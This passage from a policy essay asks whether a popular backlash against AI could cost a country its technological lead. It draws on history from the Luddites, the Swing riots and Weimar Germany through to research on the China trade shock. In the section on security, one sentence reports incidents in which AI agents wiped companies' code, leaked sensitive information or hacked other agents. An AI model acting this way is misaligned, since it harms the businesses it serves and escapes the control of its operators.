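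Data on pay, profits and prices could confirm that the losses cluster in this way while most households gain little. If most people could instead see that AI had made them better off, they would have a reason to defend it, even where some of their neighbours had lost out.

### Will the losers organise?

The argument is weakest at this step and at the last one. People who lose pay may move away, retire, stop voting or blame themselves rather than become a political force. In RAND's podcast on his work (2026), RAND researcher Michael Mazarr discusses the possibility that people who expect AI to take their jobs, or who come to rely on it to think for them, will lose their ambition. A country could weaken this way without any protest.

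People may also organise against imports and immigration. Shapiro notes that governments struggle to tax or regulate companies that can move their profits and assets abroad, but they can still control their borders. He thinks this helps explain why voters turn to tariffs and limits on migration, even when other measures might work better. Workers displaced by AI could therefore elect a government that keeps out foreign goods and workers but leaves AI companies alone.

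But politicians have good reasons to do the organising themselves. Leicht points out that AI fits stories populists already tell about rich technologists, coastal elites and companies close to the government. He expects one local shock, such as a story about AI destroying 20,000 jobs, would be enough to make the issue national. He also thinks voters would not tolerate two or three years of 8 or 9% unemployment, even if economists expected a better economy afterwards.

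Mazarr adds that AI is arriving in a country whose people already distrust its institutions. People with a little engineering knowledge could understand the principle of a railway engine, but most people who use AI don't understand how it works. He expects this to deepen the sense of lost control that populists appeal to, as the Brexit campaign did with its slogan "take back control".

Mazarr writes that popular activists in Britain's nineteenth-century reform movements typically found allies among the aristocracy and prominent cultural figures. Much may therefore depend on whether people who lose out because of AI find such allies. Polls showing that most people dislike AI would be poor evidence of this. Better evidence would be unions and candidates making AI their main cause, or larger shifts in voting in places exposed to AI than in otherwise similar places. If exposed workers mostly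 voted as before, or stopped voting, this part of the argument would fail.

### How do governments respond?

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a government trying to protect its lead could damage it. He predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the American presidential election of 2028. He cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months. At that pace, the best models in late 2028 would be some 250 times as capable as those of early 2026. He expects voters to demand action once they feel the effects themselves.

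Politicians in Washington have resisted regulation to keep American companies competitive. McGuire thinks this will backfire, because the longer they wait, the more likely they are to produce a "hastily designed reaction to a crisis". Such a reaction could do great harm to the industry without protecting Americans. He considers both today's near absence of federal regulation and a drastic pause in AI development politically unsustainable.

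McGuire calls the American lead in AI the priority on which all other national security priorities depend, and he wants to widen it by denying China chips, cloud computing and models. He shares the White House's aim but disagrees with it about how to keep the public's consent. The backlash argument therefore doesn't come only from people who want to slow AI down.

Leicht gives good reasons to expect pressure, but less reason to think that early laws would be better than late ones. Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology can regulate the wrong thing, and he thinks many of them do not yet know what to ask for. Crises also sometimes lead to good laws. The American Depression of the 1930s, which Friedman treats as an exception, brought lasting social protection.

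McGuire's forecast would look right if Congress stalled for years and then passed sweeping restrictions within months of a scandal. In Polanyi's deadlock, each new government would undo its predecessor's rules, leaving companies unable to plan. If lawmakers instead passed narrow rules and revised them as they learned, the losers would have organised without causing the damage the argument predicts.

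### Does a backlash weaken the country?

Shapiro writes that "weakened states lose geopolitical contests regardless of their technological prowess". A government that loses its people's support and moves from crisis to crisis cannot reliably pursue an industrial policy for decades, absorb economic shocks or pay for commitments abroad, even if its companies build the best models. On this view, governments that measure national power by chips, data and computing overlook how much change their societies can bear.

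Mazarr goes further and treats the contest as mainly social. RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) presents his thesis as a challenge to the assumption that mastering the technology brings national advantage. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American research institute, his earlier historical study named seven qualities that successful powers shared: national ambition, a unified identity, shared opportunity, an active state, effective institutions, a society that learns and adapts, and competitive diversity. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024) added that countries gain an advantage by adapting to the demands of their era.

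AI could strengthen or weaken these qualities. Mazarr recalls the surge of national pride when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to some of the best American ones. A person who uses AI to argue with a local government office may feel more powerful, while one who loses a job to it may feel that trying is now pointless. Economic output could rise in both cases, but Mazarr argues that output today is a poor guide to strength in fifty years.

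His theory is hard to test because the qualities are broad. Mazarr says of the learning society that "you kind of recognize it when you see it". A historian who already knows which countries succeeded may be too quick to see a learning society in them.

Evidence from Shapiro and Mazarr also counts against the simplest version of the backlash argument. Shapiro credits the welfare state with much of the West's success in the Cold War, and Mazarr thinks decades of social reform helped Britain avoid the worst outcomes of industrialisation. In both cases people demanded protection, and the countries that provided it became stronger. A backlash can therefore correct a bad policy, and whether it weakens a country depends on what people win and what the country gives up in return.

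Protecting workers can have serious drawbacks. Leicht describes how strong job protection in Germany made firms reluctant to hire people they could not later dismiss. This suited an economy that steadily improved its petrol cars, but made it hard for workers and firms to move into new industries when electric cars arrived. If the protected firms then fail, their workers lose their jobs anyway. Shapiro sees a similar problem across the European Union, which spent 3.3 trillion euros on social protection in 2023, or 19.2% of its economic output. He thinks this spending brings stability, but not control over AI platforms or their profits.

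Evidence that a backlash had weakened a country would have to show that the country fell behind comparable rivals in investment, adoption or military use, and stayed behind. Showing that a law had delayed some data centres would not be enough. The evidence would also have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the law. A moratorium that delayed construction by a year would be worthwhile if it prevented ten years of unrest, but not if the unrest was never likely. Because competition is relative, a country could suffer a severe backlash and still keep its lead if its rival suffered a worse one.

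### When the danger is to security

People can turn against AI even if everyone keeps their job. McGuire warns that people could use AI models for hacking, and that the models can guide an untrained person through engineering a dangerous virus. When he wrote, some American companies were withholding their most advanced models for fear of misuse, but no law required them to. He expects Americans to demand that their government keep dangerous AI products off the market, as it does with dangerous medicines.

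Under this argument, a single attack on a power grid or a hospital system could frighten the whole country within days, even if the harm isn't concentrated in one region or occupation and the victims don't organise. Officials could also act before voters asked them to, since protecting the country is already their job. The government would then be restricting the companies that give the country its lead, even though it wants them to win.

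The government can also cause the fear. American agencies can buy records of people's locations, purchases and browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Until recently nobody could analyse so much information about everyone, but McGuire points out that AI can now do it cheaply. If people responded by demanding limits on the government's use of AI, carelessly drafted limits could slow its adoption by the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Kahl and Mitre count that adoption as a race in its own right.

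Accidents could weaken the leading country even without public anger. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a 2026 RAND paper by Brian Jackson, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems faster and even more closely connected. He lists incidents in which agents wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information or hacked other agents. In a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

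Jackson concludes that countries should compare the benefits of AI after subtracting the damage. A second invented example shows how a leader could lose its advantage. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents, misuse and disruption, which leaves 6. A rival starts two years later and also gains 10, but manages the risks better and loses only 2, which leaves 8. Eight years after the leader started, both have accumulated 48 units, and after that the rival is ahead. This result assumes that the leader never learns to reduce its losses and that the late start costs the rival only two years' benefits. Someone who thinks the lead is worth having would dispute both assumptions, especially if the leader could use those two years to gain a lasting military advantage.

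Jackson also considers whether mass displacement could provoke violence, as some earlier technological revolutions did. His scenarios leave out how gains and losses are distributed within a country, so a country could come out well ahead by his measure even if millions of its citizens were worse off.

Security failures would support the backlash argument if they led to restrictions that long outlasted the flaws, or if they made hospitals, banks and public agencies give up useful systems. They would count against it if engineers repaired the damage quickly and people kept using AI, or if new safety rules made cautious organisations more willing to adopt AI.

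## Did unrest cost earlier technological leaders their lead?

The last step of the backlash argument is that when the people who lose out organise, their country competes worse than it otherwise would. Earlier industrial powers also faced riots, hostile votes and revolutions, so their history can help test this claim. Five episodes are useful: Britain's industrial revolution, the first wave of globalisation in the late nineteenth century, Germany from Bismarck to Hitler, the Soviet Union, and the Western welfare states of the Cold War. For each, the questions are who lost, what the state did, and whether the country kept its lead.

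The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 each country's share of world manufacturing. His figures are a rough guide to technological leadership, since a large population can produce a lot with old methods, but they show when one leading country overtook another.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
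| United States | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

### Britain, 1780 to 1850

British workers waited decades to share in the gains from industrialisation. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46% while real wages (what pay could buy) rose only 12%, as the economic historian Robert Allen showed in *Engels' pause* (2009). Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830.

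Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the demand for capital. The new machines made investment more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Owners saved much of their profit and built more mills and machines. Once they had built as much as the new technology required, wages began to rise with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. If Allen is right, the profits that workers resented also paid for the growth that later raised their grandchildren's wages.

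Some economists doubt that the pause happened. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's figures suggest. Nicholas Crafts argues that labour's share of national income changed little. He finds that wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of the goods workers made, and fell behind only when measured against the prices of the goods they bought. This weakens the claim that owners captured the gains, but workers judged their pay by the second measure.

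*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, argues that median wages eventually rose at least 15- to 20-fold because competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices. That long-run gain is compatible with a pause in wage growth that lasted for most of a working life.

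Unrest came in two main waves. The Luddites began attacking textile machinery in 1811, first in Nottinghamshire and then in Yorkshire and Lancashire, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Richard Jones, a research student who studied trial records and Home Office papers, concluded that they were skilled craftsmen defending a privileged position (University of Cambridge, 2012). The croppers who led the Yorkshire attacks had served seven-year apprenticeships to finish woollen cloth, and new machines let less skilled people do the work. Jones found that the movement never had more than a couple of thousand members in an industry of a million. Most attacks involved between four and ten people.

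Many Luddites did not object to new machinery. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, pointed out that Midlands Luddites smashed old and new equipment alike to force employers to raise wages, a method he called "collective bargaining by riot". Scattered workers without strike funds had few other ways to stop production. Croppers and farm labourers, however, did want to keep particular machines out.

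According to Hobsbawm, the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a large force to keep at home during a war. He wrote that they outnumbered the army Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. A 2014 Project Syndicate commentary repeats a popular claim that there were more troops in the disturbed areas than Wellington then had to fight Napoleon in Spain and Portugal, and a Macmillan textbook, *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, has a similar version. But the 1808 expedition was small, and by 1812 Wellington commanded several times as many men, so later writers seem to have changed the comparison. The number itself is probably about right. Dawson's online compilation, *The Battle Against the Luddites*, quotes a family history that lists 12,800 regulars, militia and volunteer cavalry, though this is a weak source.

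The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were much larger. Farm labourers committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting and machine-breaking across 45 counties, and signed threatening letters as the fictional "Captain Swing". They depended on threshing, or beating grain from its husks, for up to half their winter income, and a threshing machine let one worker do what five or ten had done by hand.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farm surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

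This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons that had little to do with their politics. Before 1830, heavy-soil parishes were about as likely to see unrest as others, but during the Swing riots they had far less. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 additional riots.

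That estimate probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the advertisements showed machines in only 36 of them. If the advertisements missed eight of every nine machines everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and each real machine would have added about 0.7 of a riot. The evidence that machines provoked riots remains strong, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

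The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only about a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these findings as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples. But the pattern is plausible, since labourers who could walk to a job in a mill had less reason to riot.

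Hobsbawm describes farmers who left their machines out for the crowd to destroy and local magistrates who advised people to stop using machines. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked these magistrates and insisted that the law protected machines like any other property. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

Parliament then extended the vote in 1832, mainly to middle-class men, and in 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills and created factory inspectors. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to a period of institutional reform. The rioters gained little. Farm labourers still could not vote, their pay rises soon disappeared, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

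Britain kept its lead through all this. Its share of world manufacturing roughly doubled between 1830 and 1860. The riots did slow mechanisation locally. Hobsbawm thinks the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", and the abstract of an earlier version of the economists' study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so it deserves less weight. Britain's lead rested on textiles, iron and steam, so the losses in threshing did not threaten it.

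### Frey's argument about rival states

In an interview, Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey explains that craft guilds once had political influence and opposed inventions that threatened their members' work. Monarchs usually sided with the guilds because they feared unrest, so new methods spread slowly and economies grew slowly. Frey calls this pattern the technology trap. In his account, Britain's government was the first to side with manufacturers against rioters.

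Frey explains the change partly by competition between nation-states, according to an online *Book review* of *The Technology Trap*. A ruler who bans a machine keeps the peace at home, but a neighbour who allows it may grow richer and afford a larger army and navy. Once the ruler fears the neighbour more than the rioters, allowing the machine becomes the safer choice. In 1779, after crowds had attacked spinning machines in Lancashire, magistrates there resolved that destroying the machines would only transfer them to another country. American officials who warn that China will build whatever the United States gives up make much the same argument.

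Hobsbawm dates the change to the civil wars and revolution of 1640 to 1660, and attributes it to who held power in England. After 1660 the state increasingly encouraged profitable enterprise, whatever its effect on workers, but for a long time its support was incomplete. When weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, the government urged both sides to negotiate, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. By the 1790s manufacturers had much more influence, and the government took their side.

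Both explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If foreign rivalry matters most, a government under pressure from abroad will back a new technology even when many of its people lose by it. If domestic power matters most, the government will back it only while the losers are politically weak. Britain's industrialisation doesn't show which matters more, because the country had strong foreign rivals and few of its workers could vote.

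### Cheap grain and the American Populists

In the next episode the losers were mainly farmers, and transport harmed them more than factory machines did. From about 1870 railways and steamships carried American grain cheaply to Europe. Wheat cost almost 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870 and about 16% more in 1913, according to the economic historians Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson. European farmers and landowners lost income, while town workers paid less for bread. Allen notes that some historians credit the imports with part of the rise in British real wages.

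Governments chose different remedies. Germany put tariffs on grain in 1879 and raised them twice in the 1880s, and France introduced its high Méline tariff in 1892. Britain kept free trade and let its wheat farming shrink. Polanyi saw the tariffs as part of the movement to protect society from the market.

Tariffs did not prevent Germany from overtaking Britain. Sibylle Lehmann and O'Rourke found that in the late nineteenth century, higher tariffs on industrial goods went with faster growth and higher tariffs on farm goods with slower growth, though the link for farm goods was often too weak to be sure of. Germany's grain tariffs may have left its people poorer than they would have been without them, but the country had enough other strengths to keep rising.

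The Americans who sold the cheap grain were angry too. Crop prices fell for much of the period, so farmers who had borrowed to buy land had to sell more wheat or cotton to repay the same debt. They also depended on railway companies that set the freight rates. In the 1890s many of them joined the People's Party, or Populists, which demanded public ownership of the railways, a graduated income tax and the coining of silver to raise prices. Its candidate won 8.5% of the presidential vote in 1892. In 1896 the party backed the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, who lost to William McKinley. Industrial workers protested too, and in 1894 President Cleveland sent federal troops to break a national railway strike.

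During these decades the United States became the world's leading industrial country, passing Britain between 1880 and 1900 on Bairoch's figures. Congress and the states later adopted several Populist demands, including a federal income tax and the direct election of senators, both in 1913. By then the United States produced almost a third of the world's manufactures. Britain had lost first place without any comparable farmers' revolt.

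These cases count against any simple rule that unrest makes a country lose its lead. A defender of the backlash argument could reply that the Populists lost in 1896, so nobody knows what their programme would have done. They wanted public control of the railways and easier credit, not to stop the new technology, and a movement with such aims could win without making a country less inventive.

### Germany, from insurance to austerity

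Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, tried to win over industrial workers while suppressing the party that spoke for them. An 1878 law banned socialist organisations and newspapers. Germany then introduced compulsory insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. The benefits were modest, and the old-age pension began at 70.

This failed as an electoral strategy. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to nearly 20% in 1890, when the ban lapsed, and in 1912 they became the largest party in parliament. But the party worked mostly through elections and trade unions, and Germany's industry kept growing. There is little evidence that insurance caused the industrial growth, but Germany's experience does show that a country can build up social protection while catching up with the leader.

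Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree to balance the budget during the Great Depression. He believed visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and about 38% by mid-1932.

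*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the cuts contributed to the party's rise by comparing a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections from 1930 to 1933. Brüning's government set the cuts nationally, but they hurt some places more than others, depending on how much each had relied on money from Berlin. The paper used these earlier spending patterns to separate the effect of austerity from that of local politics. It also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but taxes and spending differed.

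*Fiscal Austerity and the Rise of the Nazis* (2020), a column reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in austerity, a typical difference between places, was associated with a Nazi vote share two to five percentage points higher. Most of these extra votes came from Brüning's own Centre Party. The unemployed were more likely to vote Communist, while people slightly better off, who had more to lose from higher taxes and lower spending, tended to favour the Nazis. Places that cut health spending more had higher death rates and larger Nazi gains. Hitler attacked Brüning's last decree in a mass pamphlet and predicted that it would help his party to victory.

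Austerity was one cause among several. The Nazis won 18.3% of the vote only two months after the first austerity plan, so much of their early rise must have had other causes. The estimate comes from comparing places, so it leaves out any effect austerity had on the whole country at once, and the total effect could be larger than estimated.

Germany is the clearest case of a country that lost its lead because its politics broke down. Before 1933 German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scholars, many of whom moved to Britain and the United States, and then began a war that left Germany ruined and divided. The voters who brought the Nazis close to power were reacting to unemployment, lost services and the politicians they blamed, not rejecting technology, but the regime that followed damaged German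 science anyway. This suggests that a backlash over living standards could matter for AI policy even if voters never mention AI.

### The Soviet Union

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, made many Americans fear that the Soviet Union had taken the scientific lead. But Soviet planners put heavy industry and weapons ahead of housing, food and consumer goods. In 1973 Soviet output per person was still a little over a third of the American level, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates.

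The Soviet state used force against open protest. In June 1962 it raised the price of meat and butter just as managers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk were cutting piece rates. The workers went on strike and marched into the city centre, where soldiers fired on the crowd and killed more than 20 people. The authorities kept the killings secret. For years afterwards they avoided openly raising basic food prices for fear of more unrest, and the cost of subsidies grew.

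Shapiro argues in The Ideas Letter that the Soviet system could mobilise resources quickly but had trouble winning legitimacy or adapting, and that its brittleness proved fatal. He does not test this claim. The system lasted almost three decades after Novocherkassk, so an observer at the time could reasonably have called it stable.

Frey's later book, *How Progress Ends*, suggests an economic explanation. Frey argues that decentralised institutions are better at exploring new technologies, while bureaucracies are good at scaling up those that already work. This would help to explain why Soviet planners could build steelworks and power stations quickly but then struggled to find new sources of growth. The Asian Century Institute's review of the book, *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026), describes the result as a spurt of catch-up growth followed by stagnation.

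The order of events supports Frey more than the backlash argument. Growth had been weak for over a decade by July 1989, when hundreds of thousands of Soviet coal miners went on strike over pay, food supplies and a shortage of soap. Here, economic decline led to mass unrest. Lack of consent may still have mattered earlier, because people who can't complain safely can't tell planners what is going wrong, but that effect is hard to measure. Sputnik is clear evidence against the idea that a lead in the most visible technology decides a long contest.

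### Did the Cold War bring reform in the West?

Western countries also had losers after 1945, as machines displaced millions of farm workers and coal and textile towns declined. Governments expanded pensions, health care and unemployment insurance, and the United States kept its technological lead over the Soviet Union in most fields. Shapiro credits these programmes with much of the West's eventual success, while Mazarr said on RAND's podcast that Western societies prevailed because they were more dynamic, innovative, open and adaptable.

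The two explanations are hard to separate, since the same countries had both welfare states and open societies. The United States fits the first explanation less well, because it led in technology with a smaller welfare state than most of Western Europe had. It also had urban riots and mass protests against the Vietnam War in the 1960s, and still landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969.

Rivalry may itself have produced some of the reforms. Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* that this happened in an earlier period. In their account, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the founding in 1919 of the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties, led employers and politicians elsewhere to shorten working hours and extend social insurance for fear that their own workers might revolt.

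Rasmussen and Knutsen traced this reasoning in Norwegian archives. They then compared countries, using labour movements' links to the Comintern's first meeting as a sign that elites had reason to fear revolution. Countries facing a greater threat expanded social policy much more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. But countries with militant workers may also have had strong unions that could win reforms without any fear of revolution. The archival evidence helps to address this objection, but only for Norway.

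The Cold War had similar effects in the United States. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for science teaching and student loans. In the 1950s, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation embarrassed the country abroad, as the legal historian Mary Dudziak describes in *Cold War Civil Rights*. But rivalry also encouraged suspicion. American officials revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and helped lead its missile programme.

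The mechanism that Rasmussen and Knutsen describe may not carry over to the AI race. Communism worried Western elites because it attracted some of their own workers. China competes with the United States in AI, but few American clerks or graduates want its political model. An American employer can therefore fear Chinese companies without feeling any need to make concessions to staff.

### Ding and Taylor on the pattern

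Jeffrey Ding, whose work on the spread of inventions Sullivan cites, offers one explanation of why some leaders survived unrest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that power goes to the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely, rather than the one that dominates the newest industries. This spread takes decades, and Ding thinks it depends on training many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to each trade.

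Ding attributes Britain's advantage in the first industrial revolution to its many mechanics, who could build, repair and improve iron machinery. Mazarr similarly says that French scientists advanced science as much as British ones did, but that Britain had more private capital and better networks of engineers to put ideas to use. Ding also argues that the United States later overtook Britain by training more mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools through many industries, although Germany led in chemicals. A separate study by Ding supports Sullivan's point that the Soviet Union failed to spread inventions.

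According to Ding's theory, unrest threatens a country's lead when it keeps a technology out of ordinary use in many industries for a long time. The Luddites and Swing rioters stopped machines only in certain trades and counties, and the Populists hardly tried to block technology. A protest that blocked one high-profile invention might do less harm to a country's lead than hospitals, schools and firms quietly refusing to use a technology at all.

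Mark Zachary Taylor, another political scientist, focuses more on why governments support innovation. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he points out that new technology creates losers, who use politics to slow it down. Governments overcome this resistance when they fear foreign enemies or economic dependence more than conflict at home, a condition Taylor calls creative insecurity. Israel and Taiwan are good examples, because both are small, face serious threats and have become unusually inventive.

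Taylor's theory is similar to Frey's account of Britain, and it fits 1812, when the government was fighting Napoleon and crushed the Luddites. It fits the United States of the 1890s badly, because the country took the industrial lead despite bitter conflicts at home and no serious foreign threat. It also fits the Soviet Union badly, because Soviet leaders feared the West intensely and allowed little open opposition, but the country's advances were mainly in weapons and space. Ding's theory explains both cases better.

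Neither theory explains Germany after 1933 well. It had excellent engineers and firms that were good at using new technology, and its new rulers were obsessed with foreign enemies. But its institutions could not restrain the government. The German case suggests that unrest is most dangerous when it changes the regime, even if the people behind it do not object to machines.

### How far the history applies to AI

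Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they were chosen with hindsight. Historians focus on countries that became leaders. Countries where guilds or frightened rulers blocked machines early never had an industrial lead to lose, so they aren't among the five. If Frey is right about the centuries before industrialisation, successful resistance was common then and did enormous harm. Many other things also affected who led, including coal, empire, immigration, the size of the home market and two world wars.

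Another difference is that the Luddites had no political rights, while people who lose work today can vote, as Frey (2019) argues in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*. He expects long-term growth to suffer if they vote to block new technology. Voting could also make violence less likely by giving people another way to be heard. In Britain, the reforms that spared later generations some of the hardship came mostly after the riots.

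AI's effects may also come at a different pace. The first threshing machine dates from 1786, 44 years before the riots. Caprettini and Voth think this case was especially explosive because, once prices fell, the machines spread quickly through whole districts and removed the main winter income of much of the workforce without creating skilled jobs. They contrast it with more recent technologies, which affected smaller groups more gradually. AI could follow either pattern, depending on how many occupations it affects at once and whether people who lose work can find something comparable nearby.

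Britain in 1830 was also much further ahead of its rivals than the United States is now. It could do without threshing machines in some counties for a generation and still dominate world industry. A country whose rival is only months behind could lose its lead through delays of that length, even if the unrest causing them is much milder than the Swing riots.

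## Did competition from China turn voters towards populists?

Unlike most Luddites, Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 could vote, and economists have compared local job losses with local election results. Their research is the best evidence on a weak step in the backlash argument, the claim that people who lose out turn to politicians who promise to reverse the change.

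### What the China shock was

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) attribute this growth mainly to reforms inside China that lowered trade barriers, dismantled much of central planning and made factories far more productive. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, ending the yearly decision on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of the American market for manufactures rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off.

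*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) finds that towns exposed to import competition lost factory jobs, and for about a decade did not gain enough other jobs to make up for them. Most economists had expected workers who lost jobs to imports to find others in a different industry or region, and the harm to spread so thinly that no town would suffer much.

Estimates of how many factory jobs the US lost to Chinese competition vary. David Autor and Gordon Hanson, who warned of a second shock, have done much of this research with David Dorn of the University of Zurich. *How the China Trade Shock Impacted U.S. Manufacturing Workers and Labor Markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in those years. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) follows the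 effects to 2019 and attributes to China 55% of the fall in the share of the population working in manufacturing. The two figures cover different periods and use different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who blames China for most of the lost factory jobs is relying on the larger one.

### How researchers measured exposure

Jobs and votes in a town change for many reasons, so a comparison of the same town before and after 2000 would prove little. Autor and colleagues instead compare places that were more and less exposed to Chinese imports. They divide the United States into commuting zones, groups of neighbouring counties that share a labour market, and work out each zone's exposure in three steps:

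1. For each manufacturing industry, they divide the growth in American imports from China by the size of the American market for those goods in 1991. The size of the market is what American factories shipped, plus imports, minus exports.
2. They multiply the result by the industry's share of all jobs in the zone before the shock.
3. They add up the results for all the industries.

As a formula, the exposure of place *i* is:

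Eᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × ΔMⱼ / (Yⱼ + Mⱼ − Xⱼ)

Here Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in place *i* who work in industry *j*, and Lᵢ is the number who work there in any industry. ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports from China. Yⱼ, Mⱼ and Xⱼ are the industry's American shipments, imports and exports in 1991.

Two invented towns show how exposure is calculated. Each has 100,000 jobs, 20,000 of them in factories that make furniture or machinery. The American furniture market is worth $50 billion, and furniture imports from China grow by $8 billion, or 16% of the market. The machinery market is worth $200 billion, and imports from China grow by $4 billion, or 2%. In the first town 5,000 people make furniture and 15,000 make machinery, so its exposure is 5% × 16 + 15% × 2, or 1.1 percentage points. In the second, 1,500 make furniture and 18,500 make machinery, so its exposure is 1.5% × 16 + 18.5% × 2, or about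 0.6 points.

The towns have the same number of factory workers and differ only in what they make. Autor and colleagues aim for the same kind of comparison by controlling for the share of jobs in manufacturing. The 0.49-point gap between the towns is also the real gap between a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure (more exposed than three quarters of districts) and one at the 25th. The voting results below use this gap.

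Imports from China also grow when American demand rises. In a housing boom, people buy more furniture, so Chinese exporters sell more and American furniture factories hire more workers. A researcher who looked only at American imports could then conclude that Chinese competition did little harm. To avoid this error, Autor and colleagues use an instrument, a second measure that moves with Chinese competition but not with American demand. Their instrument is the growth of imports from China in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If imports of Chinese furniture also surge in Finland and Japan, the likely cause is something that happened in China.

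They first predict each zone's exposure from these other countries' imports and the zone's own industries ten years earlier. Then they relate only this predicted exposure to changes in jobs or votes. The method assumes that rich countries did not all start wanting the same goods at the same time. If they did, the predicted exposure would partly reflect shared demand as well as Chinese supply, and the estimates would probably understate the harm.

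### Places recovered, but many workers did not

*Places versus people* uses census records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. In a zone with exposure to Chinese competition one standard deviation above average, manufacturing lost jobs equal to 0.8% of the original working-age population by 2010 and 1.4% by 2019. The 2019 loss equals about one in seven manufacturing workers.

By 2019, despite losing factory jobs, exposed zones had gained so many jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, that their total employment had grown faster than elsewhere. But their working-age population had grown faster still, so the share of adults with a job remained about one percentage point lower. About two thirds of the extra jobs were in the bottom third of the earnings scale, whereas most of the lost factory jobs had been in the middle or top third.

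Most of the people who took the new jobs were not the people who had lost the old ones. Many had been too young to work in 2000, and they were more likely than the people already working there to be women, graduates, immigrants or American-born Hispanics. Factory workers in exposed places became less likely to move away, the opposite of what economists had predicted. Autor and colleagues suggest possible reasons such as family ties, attachment to the place, lack of money for a move, and trouble in other towns with similar industries. Most older factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay rose less than that of similar workers elsewhere.

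Such a town was busy in 2019, but a man who had worked in its furniture factory since the 1990s could have good reason to think it had left him behind. The odds that a worker in an exposed zone was an American-born white man without a degree had fallen by about 6% compared with less exposed zones. The damage in exposed places went beyond pay to include more deaths from drug overdoses and more children growing up in poor, single-parent homes.

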